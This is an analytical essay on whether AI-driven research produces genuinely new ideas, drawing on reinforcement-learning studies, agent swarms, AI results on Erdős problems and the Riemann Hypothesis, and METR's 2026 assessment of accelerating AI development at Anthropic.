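*OMEGA* (2025) helps to separate these results with a set of mathematics tests based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. Exploratory problems are harder versions of ones the model has practised, compositional problems require two skills the model learned separately, and transformative problems require an unfamiliar method. Reinforcement learning gave Qwen models clear gains on exploratory problems, limited gains on compositional ones and almost none on transformative ones.

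Wang and colleagues' longer problems are exploratory in this sense because they repeat the same kind of operation more times, while learning f(g(x)) is compositional. The results on those tasks therefore conflict less with *OMEGA* than they first appear to, although the success with combined functions suggests that models can learn to combine skills when the training requires it.

The twenty-step example also shows why a new method is much harder to learn. Suppose one of the 20 steps is an unusual idea that the model produces only once in a million attempts. Raising the other 19 steps from 50% to 95% makes success about 200,000 times more likely, but the model still solves the problem only once in 2.6 million attempts. Training on other problems helps only if it also makes that idea more likely. Until then, attempts at the problem itself provide no training signal.

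### Small models and short training

Most of these studies use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, because reinforcement learning is expensive. Training was often short. Yue and colleagues' longest reported run had 450 steps, and Wang and colleagues' had 100. Most tasks were mathematics problems with a single short answer. Yue and colleagues suggest that models might find more if they could act over many turns and learn from the response to each action, but none of these comparisons tests that.

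The starting models also differ. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models went straight from general training to reinforcement learning. ProRL's starting model had already been trained on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so it had less left to gain from reinforcement learning, and some of its "base" abilities came from DeepSeek-R1.

Leading AI companies have not published comparable tests of their strongest models before and after reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same crossing appears in those models. A stronger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, which gives training more correct solutions to reinforce. It also leaves fewer unsolved problems that could reveal an improvement. The 14-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues studied already solved more than 80% of the questions before reinforcement learning, so testing a much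 stronger model would require far harder questions.

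## Whether more attempts and more agents bring new ideas

Unsolved problems are a harder test of amplification than competition questions, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. In 2026, AI companies began to use swarms, large groups of agents working in parallel, on such problems. Ramez Naam argues that more agents get through a list of problems faster, but that on harder problems the gain from each extra agent shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. This is one reason Naam has doubts about the research loop.

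He ranks the possible returns from best to worst. If returns follow a power law, output grows as the number of agents raised to a fixed exponent. If they are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, for example five points on a test. The table compares large swarms with a single agent under each of these examples.

| Returns from adding agents | 1,000 agents | 1 billion agents |
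|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000 times | 1 billion times |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 32 times | 32,000 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | 4 times | 63 times |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | 2 times | 8 times |
| Logarithmic | 15 points more | 45 points more |

The forecasts Naam criticises assume at least proportional returns. He reads the clearest evidence from larger teams of agents as showing logarithmic returns or worse, which would be too weak to sustain the research loop. Suppose research output rises by one unit each time the number of agents doubles, and each doubling of software efficiency needs 10% more research than the last. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 agents raises output from 10 units to 11, which is just enough. Going from one million to two million raises it from 20 to 21, a gain of only 5%, which is too little to sustain the loop.

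The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Naam compares the curves at 100 agents, then extends them to a billion, ten million times as many. He acknowledges that the experiments are imperfect, that he would like more data, and that better ways of dividing up the work could change the picture. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the argument matters while models keep improving so fast. His doubt seems reasonable, because a new model that solves a problem once in ten attempts, where the old one needed 1,000, helps about as much on that problem as having 100 times as many agents. This is a reason to expect progress from better models, but Naam's claim about swarms could still be true.

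Logarithmic growth can also include new ideas. Suppose there are 60 open problems in six groups of ten. A single attempt solves a problem in the easiest group one time in ten, in the next group one time in 100, and so on down to one in a million. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves roughly ten more problems, so the total grows logarithmically, but the added solutions are ones that the earlier effort would almost never have found. That would count as success in Christiano's search for rare ideas, though it would take a great many attempts. Naam's case is stronger if the curve flattens faster than this, because some problems would then stay unsolved at any number of attempts a laboratory could afford.

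### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test that provides some data on this question. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the ones he considered hardest and most interesting. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. The AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

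In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

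| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

The single run at $300 per conjecture cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions. On Naam's scale that is a power law with an exponent of about 0.4, which is better than logarithmic but well short of proportional. The exponent is only a rough estimate because it rests on five solutions and a changing set-up.

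The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went on attempts that failed. The expense came from not knowing in advance which conjectures would be solved.

Chance played a part for three of the five. A conjecture that Astra solves in a third of its attempts would remain unsolved after three attempts about 30% of the time, so a few of the unsolved ones may need only another try or two. Most of them are probably much harder for Astra than that, or it would have solved more. Adamczewski and Bloom also tested a larger budget by accident, because Astra's prices were about twice what they had assumed. Its failed attempts in the main run therefore went on to about $550 instead of stopping at $300. The extra spending led to one more solution, the $405 disproof of conjecture 1, which they left out of the official score.

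Extra attempts at the same conjecture sometimes brought different ideas. On a first, superficial reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of conjecture 74 and three among the four proofs of conjecture 126, while the two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same. The sharpening view would lead one to expect less variety, with extra attempts only repeating the model's most likely answer. But the variety was clearest on the first two conjectures, which Astra solved on every attempt, so it didn't need the extra ideas to solve them.

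AI systems in general have settled more than five of the 68 conjectures. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the count had reached 17 by 29 October, largely because OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that month, which settled many of the conjectures. We can't tell from the count how much of the increase came from a stronger model and how much from more attempts. The count also isn't comparable with Astra's score, because outside solvers had no $300 limit and did not have to write their proofs in Lean.

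Requiring a formal proof can add a lot of work. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI notes that a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalise a deep earlier result that the Lean library lacked. A model may therefore find the right idea but run out of money while formalising it.

### What was new in the solutions

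Bloom had previously criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture and two others, which were famous in their fields. He chose the 68 conjectures hoping that their solutions would matter as much.

Conjecture 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, form such a set. The largest of the first n powers of two is half of 2^n, and mathematicians had found sets of n numbers whose largest is about 22% of 2^n. Erdős conjectured that this percentage could not fall below some fixed level above zero, however many numbers the set contained. Astra proved that it can fall as close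 to zero as one likes. The proof builds a sequence of matrices with special properties and turns them into sets of numbers. It does not give the size of the sets, though Bloom expects a little more work would supply it.

Linear algebra is among the most familiar tools in mathematics, but nobody had used it to settle this question in 95 years. Bloom found the argument easier to follow after restating it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. In Boden's terms, this looks like a good combination of known ideas. Astra's answer to conjecture 74 was also surprising, because Erdős and two colleagues had suspected the opposite, but Adamczewski and Bloom describe the argument as elementary. They warn that a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones.

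OpenAI's announcements are harder to assess because they leave out the failures. On 1 August 2026, the company published ten new results by Astra, before the model's release. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean certificates and that none had gone through peer review. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that Astra had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that the company has not disclosed how many, or how much the failed attempts cost. Without that number, readers can't tell whether Astra solved ten of 20 problems or ten of 2,000, which would be very different achievements.

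Some of the ten may not have needed Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a comment that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the results, the existence of algebraic objects called non-sofic groups, in ordinary chat sessions. This is a rough version of the equal-resources test, and the older models passed it. The test wasn't quite fair, because knowing that a problem has a solution, and which way the answer goes, is a large advantage. But it suggests that models had been able to solve some open problems for a while before anyone asked them to.

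The October release is more mixed. OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether their solutions can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Naam says that around 10,000 agents worked at the same time for 88 hours, which adds up to about 100 years of work for one agent. Running them in parallel certainly saved time but, as Naam says, the number of agents doesn't measure what each one contributed. Running 100 agents on the same problem would be one way to find out.

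Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results on fluid equations on the day of OpenAI's announcement. On 20 November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Progress on the problem probably did not require a swarm of thousands of agents.

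On the same day, Alpöge made a larger announcement, about the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread out. Claude had already worked on the hypothesis in August and failed to settle it, though Anthropic reported a partial result as a by-product. The paper on that result, by Claude (2026), proves that at least about two thirds of the zeros lie on the line. According to the paper, Claude produced and verified the argument. A person posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians independently rederived the argument.

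Anthropic has also described a 54-hour session on the hypothesis, in which a coordinating model sent out sub-agents that each saw only a written brief and the files listed in it. The coordinator also asked for a control, a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that would also prove the hypothesis for this function must contain a mistake, so the sub-agents could reject bad ideas without a complete proof. A proof checker alone can't provide this kind of partial feedback.

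The proof Alpöge released in November is 17 million lines of Lean and has no human-readable version. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its main mathematical library, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false argument.

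This is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but it isn't a review by mathematicians who have understood the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

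#### Who contributed what

Alpöge's own account is the main evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work on whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that technique with a series of transformations and that Claude determined the right length for the series. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length equal to the square root of a quantity in the argument.

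Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end. He also acknowledges that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing the ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a remark quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

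The contrast between August and November is more relevant to whether more attempts bring new ideas than the division of credit is. In August, a person guided the investigation, Claude did the mathematics, and the Riemann hypothesis stayed open. In the autumn, Alpöge, a number theorist who had wanted to solve the problem since his student days, chose the line of attack. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of the main work to 6 October and the breakthrough to 15 November. The model may also have changed, since IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not name the version of Claude. Alpöge's direction, a better model and more attempts could each explain the success, and nobody has published enough to separate their effects.

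#### Whether the proof contains a new idea

Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that people prize problems like this one because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new link between seemingly unconnected areas. As Alpöge describes it, the proof is closer to a new link, because it uses tools from another part of number theory to extend Stepanov's method to a setting where it had not worked. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, told Scientific American that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

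The proof may be easier to understand than its 17 million lines suggest. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut it to some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, so most of the length was not ideas. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, AlphaGo's 2016 move against Lee Sedol that professionals at first took for a mistake. The comparison is good in at least one respect, because in both cases an exact check showed that the idea worked before experts could explain why.

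Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of a rival proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford University, considers it credible and says that it takes a completely different approach. If it holds up, one person could have reached the result alone, and the autumn's work would look more like a gain in speed, taking under six weeks instead of 12 years. But the autumn's proof could still contain ideas that Masullo's lacks, so mathematicians may learn more from the two together than from either alone.

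### Research questions without an exact check

Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

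They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped them after a poor result, and moved on to something less ambitious.

In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours defending the claim that no method of this kind could work, which one grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

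Spending the money would probably not have been enough. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days and made no novel contribution either. It spent most of the budget trying out hypotheses and had little left to test its best one properly. Giving Opus 4.8 more reasoning at each step improved its work over earlier trial runs, but Kirgis and colleagues doubt more days would have changed much.

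The agents could start fresh sub-agents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, which is the easiest way to get an independent attempt, but they rarely used them for that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these agents managed their own resources badly, but weaker evidence about what 100 separate runs would have produced. If one run in 50 leads to a publishable idea, a handful of runs would very likely produce none.

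Someone would still have to find that one good paper among the 50. The agents' own reviewer read their drafts about 15 times, never accepted one, and raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders. Kirgis and colleagues think this may show a generation–verification gap that reinforcement learning could use. But every draft the reviewer saw was bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have made the same decisions.

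The study has other limits. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. They also had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research, and both main suppliers have since released stronger models. Before the runs, 12 of the collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Their median guess was 30%, so the rejections did not surprise most of them.

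Agents have done much better on AI research that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples. In one, a team of parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem in AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents reportedly outperformed a limited human comparison. In another, a large automated search for ways to speed up NanoGPT training beat its human baseline, although METR's test on an already fast version had produced only small improvements. In both examples, the agents were given a number to improve and did not have to decide whether it was the right one.

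### Why extra attempts go further in mathematics

A proof checker can pick out one correct proof among 10,000 attempts. Without an exact check, more attempts can make the choice harder. Kirgis and colleagues' agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewing tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early versions. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight. A swarm with 1,000 drafts would find many that the most lenient tool would recommend accepting, even if few of them were good.

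Checking is also quick in mathematics. According to HeadTopics, one program accepted the entire proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about three and a quarter minutes. In the persona project, the agent's last test of a new method took nine hours on three graphics processors, and its failure ruled out only that method on that data. Many agents doing this kind of research on a fixed supply of chips would spend much of their time waiting for results, while agents doing mathematics would need chips mainly for their own reasoning.

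People had also done some of the hardest work in advance. Erdős posed or popularised the 68 conjectures, and Bloom picked them out of 652 unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures solving problems, not finding them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right lemma than to prove it. But this can't be the whole difference, because Kirgis and colleagues also gave their agents a question. Those agents lacked judgement about the smaller questions along the way, such as whether a failed test had refuted the idea or was just a bad test. In mathematics, a model can often settle this with a counterexample or a control like the one Anthropic's coordinator asked for. In experimental work, it usually has to design a better experiment and pay to run it.

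The boundary between the two kinds of work isn't fixed. A laboratory can turn part of an open question into a score, as the researchers on weak supervision did, and then have a swarm of agents work on it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions and how much consists of improving well-defined measures. If it is mostly the latter, agents that would fail at writing a conference paper could still do a large share of the work.

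## Whether AI development inside laboratories is slowing or speeding up

One way to study the research loop is to measure how fast a leading AI company as a whole improves its models. METR did this at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Even 1.3 is hard to reconcile with the view that progress should already be slowing. METR writes in its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked speed-up would be surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on more computing power.

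METR's staff had access to Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

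METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Its funding is one reason to trust it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of them.

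### How the slope comparison works

The main evidence that Anthropic left in the public report is a graph of successive models' scores over time on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Steady progress would appear as a straight line on this graph. METR found that the line was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

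That interval allows for scatter in the scores, but not for every choice in the calculation, such as which tests to include and how to weight them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for the research group 80,000 Hours, says that almost every version of the analysis gave about two, so 1.1 seems to be unusual.

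| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord, allowing for one unusually large training run | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The newest models have a large influence because they sit at the end of a short line. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased ones, which finished training between July and October. Without models like these, the bend in the line is less convincing. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise. ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

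Ord's objection about that jump is that Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez considers this the best objection she has seen. If the index rose by 19 points in a year and five of those came from the size of that run, the remaining 14 would be only 1.4 times the old pace of 10 points a year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but this doesn't fully answer Ord's objection. Compute can grow at the same average rate and still increase in uneven jumps. A large jump just after the date where the two lines meet would make the second line look steeper. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its analysis that was not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling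 more seriously. This is a reasonable defence of METR, but outsiders can't use redacted evidence to choose between 1.4 and 1.9. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the result on public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but the test convinced him.

The old pace may not be a fair baseline for the other figure, 1.4. METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. A company that has fallen behind can move quickly for a while by adopting methods its rivals have already worked out, and this would look like acceleration on its own graph. METR also suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals did, which would make its progress look smaller relative to theirs than it was.

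According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have reached the same scores about a year later. No version of this comparison can show whether the time was saved by new ideas or by carrying out the old methods twice as fast. The old methods may also have been about to stop producing gains, with new ideas keeping progress going, in which case the comparison would understate how much those ideas mattered.

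### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot account for how long it has lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, which is consistent with AI playing a role, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

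An earlier acceleration had a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of AI capability. Its researchers fitted several kinds of curve to past data, including a straight line and a curve that steepens without limit, and checked how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. This test is stricter than choosing the curve closest to the known points, because a more flexible curve nearly always comes closer. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which people developed. Progress can therefore speed up suddenly because of one good method, without AI doing much of the research.

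If Anthropic's pace doubled and 80% of the acceleration came from AI, other factors would account for 20 points of the 100% increase, so without AI Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would then be making progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. Setting that ratio equal to 1/(1−k) gives a rough value for k, the strength of the feedback loop. The table shows k for different speed-ups, assuming AI's share is 80% in each.

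| Overall speed-up | Pace without AI | Gain from AI | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 times | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times | 0.53 |

Naam's estimate for k, 0.1 to 0.2, fits only the lowest speed-up that METR considers plausible. The value of about 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures fits the highest. None of these values is close to 1, where the loop would sustain itself. The conversion probably underestimates k somewhat, because feedback takes time to have its full effect and AI already helped a little in the earlier period. But if the index overstates real progress, k is lower than the table shows.

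### Faster work or better ideas

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are still a small part of the speedup. METR saw some signs that this part would soon grow. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On this evidence, most of the acceleration comes from people who choose the questions themselves and use AI to work faster.

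Faster work can change what people find. One researcher told METR that Anthropic had discovered very promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Suppose one idea in 50 works. A team that tests ten ideas a month would find a good one every five months on average. If Claude lets the team test 100 a month, it would find two every month, even though neither the team nor Claude has become better at having ideas. This is Christiano's search for rare ideas, carried out by a company that uses experiments to find out which ideas are good.

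How much AI development speeds up depends on whether the extra ideas are as good as the old ones. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the gain in researchers' productivity from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as useful as before, Kwa argues, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with his conclusion.

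The argument depends on how well code can replace other work. If a researcher spends half her time on things other than code, and every piece of code needs its share of that other work, then even instant coding only doubles the amount of code she can use. An eightfold rise in code means either that researchers now use code in place of some other work, for example by running an experiment they would once have thought through on paper, or that much of the new code adds little. One commenter on Kwa's argument suggests that people can now test more product ideas at lower cost but find good ones about as often as before. The extra tests are worth a great deal if that means as often per idea, but almost nothing if it means as often per month, because then the ideas that were waiting for someone to code them were not the good ones.

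Staff give much larger figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, those with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the company.

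Even if the reported twelvefold gain is accurate, progress may be only about twice as fast. In the returns equation from the economics of the research loop, with λ at 0.4, 12 times as much effort makes progress 2.7 times as fast. If staff do 12 times as much thinking but have the same chips for experiments, and thinking and chips count equally, effort is only about 3.5 times as great and progress about 1.6 times as fast. Diminishing returns to effort could therefore roughly account for the gap between these self-reports and the benchmark scores, but so could exaggeration.

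Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had done the rating. If Claude's quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about a third faster. Most of a doubling would still have to come from Claude's help with the work that people lead, as the staff told METR. The share may also have risen because staff began to hand over tasks that Claude could already do, rather than because Claude became capable of harder research.

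This trend looks very different from Naam's reading of OpenAI's records, in which the research tasks that models could do reliably stayed at about 15 minutes long. The two companies use different models and measures, so the figures don't strictly conflict. A company can give AI a growing share of its work by splitting it into more short tasks, even if the longest task AI can do stays the same. In that case people still do the splitting, which is the hard part of Christiano's scheme. If Claude has instead been taking on longer projects, the two companies' experiences do differ. The percentage of work that Claude leads isn't enough to tell which of these is happening.

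#### Tasks that are easy to mark

The index covers tasks with clear answers, which may be where AI has improved most. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time on some software projects that would take a person years or even decades. The forecast covers only projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. An index full of such tasks would rise steeply while AI improved more slowly at work that is harder to judge, such as the conference papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to write.

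The index could also understate the speed-up. As Rodriguez reports, METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not sped up much, although AI systems have begun to help solve famous open problems. A test made of competition questions cannot measure such results. METR therefore lists among its limitations that the index may exaggerate the speed-up, because it concentrates on checkable tasks, and that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. The second limitation is more interesting for the question of new insight, because the results that experts found most original hardly affect the index.

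### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of its research progress. By then, it planned to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

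The estimate of 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2, given its interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration then under way.

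In a filing for its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic said it had crossed its line. According to Rodriguez, the company based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models, and said only that it was evaluating the implications. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and a company about to sell shares has reasons to describe its progress as fast. Those reasons don't explain why its August report understated its progress. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands on its safety policy.

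The threshold is defined by the pace of progress, regardless of how AI contributes to it. A company could cross it because its staff have excellent AI assistants, even if no model could carry out a research programme alone. This may not matter much for the risks that concern Anthropic, since two years of progress in one year halves the time to prepare, whether people or models had the ideas. But crossing the threshold would do little to settle whether repeated rounds of self-improvement produce new reasoning.

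### Which predictions of the falling-returns view survive

The simplest version of the falling-returns view, in which AI progress should already be slowing because the easy ideas are gone, is hard to reconcile with METR's findings. Even the lower estimates of 1.3 or 1.4 are above one. Lambert's expectation of roughly straight-line progress also looks weaker at Anthropic, where progress appears to curve upwards on the index, the natural scale for testing it. If Ord is right about the jump, or if Anthropic was mainly catching up, the curve is much slighter and Lambert's expectation fits better.

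METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this assessment because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. The finding is evidence against a ceiling within the next year, but the effort needed for each improvement could still be rising. A laboratory that needs 10% more effort for each improvement than for the last has no bottleneck as long as it can supply that effort.

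A year of faster progress does not refute the falling-returns view's central claim that r is below 1. For example, if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is ⅔. Suppose that, with these values, a laboratory adds people and chips just fast enough to triple its software efficiency every year. If AI assistance then gives it a one-time eightfold increase in research effort, progress jumps to 2.3 times the old pace. But the laboratory also uses up easy ideas faster, so the pace falls back.

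| Time since AI help arrived | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Start | 2.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 1.2 times |

In this example, the average pace over the first year is about 1.7 times the old one, comfortably within METR's interval. A single slope for the whole year therefore can't distinguish a loop that is speeding up from a boost that has begun to fade. Other evidence counts somewhat against fading. METR saw indications that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and staff reported twice as much benefit from the newest model as they had from Mythos 5. But the evidence on growth rates was largely redacted by Anthropic, and the staff reports come from Slack polls.

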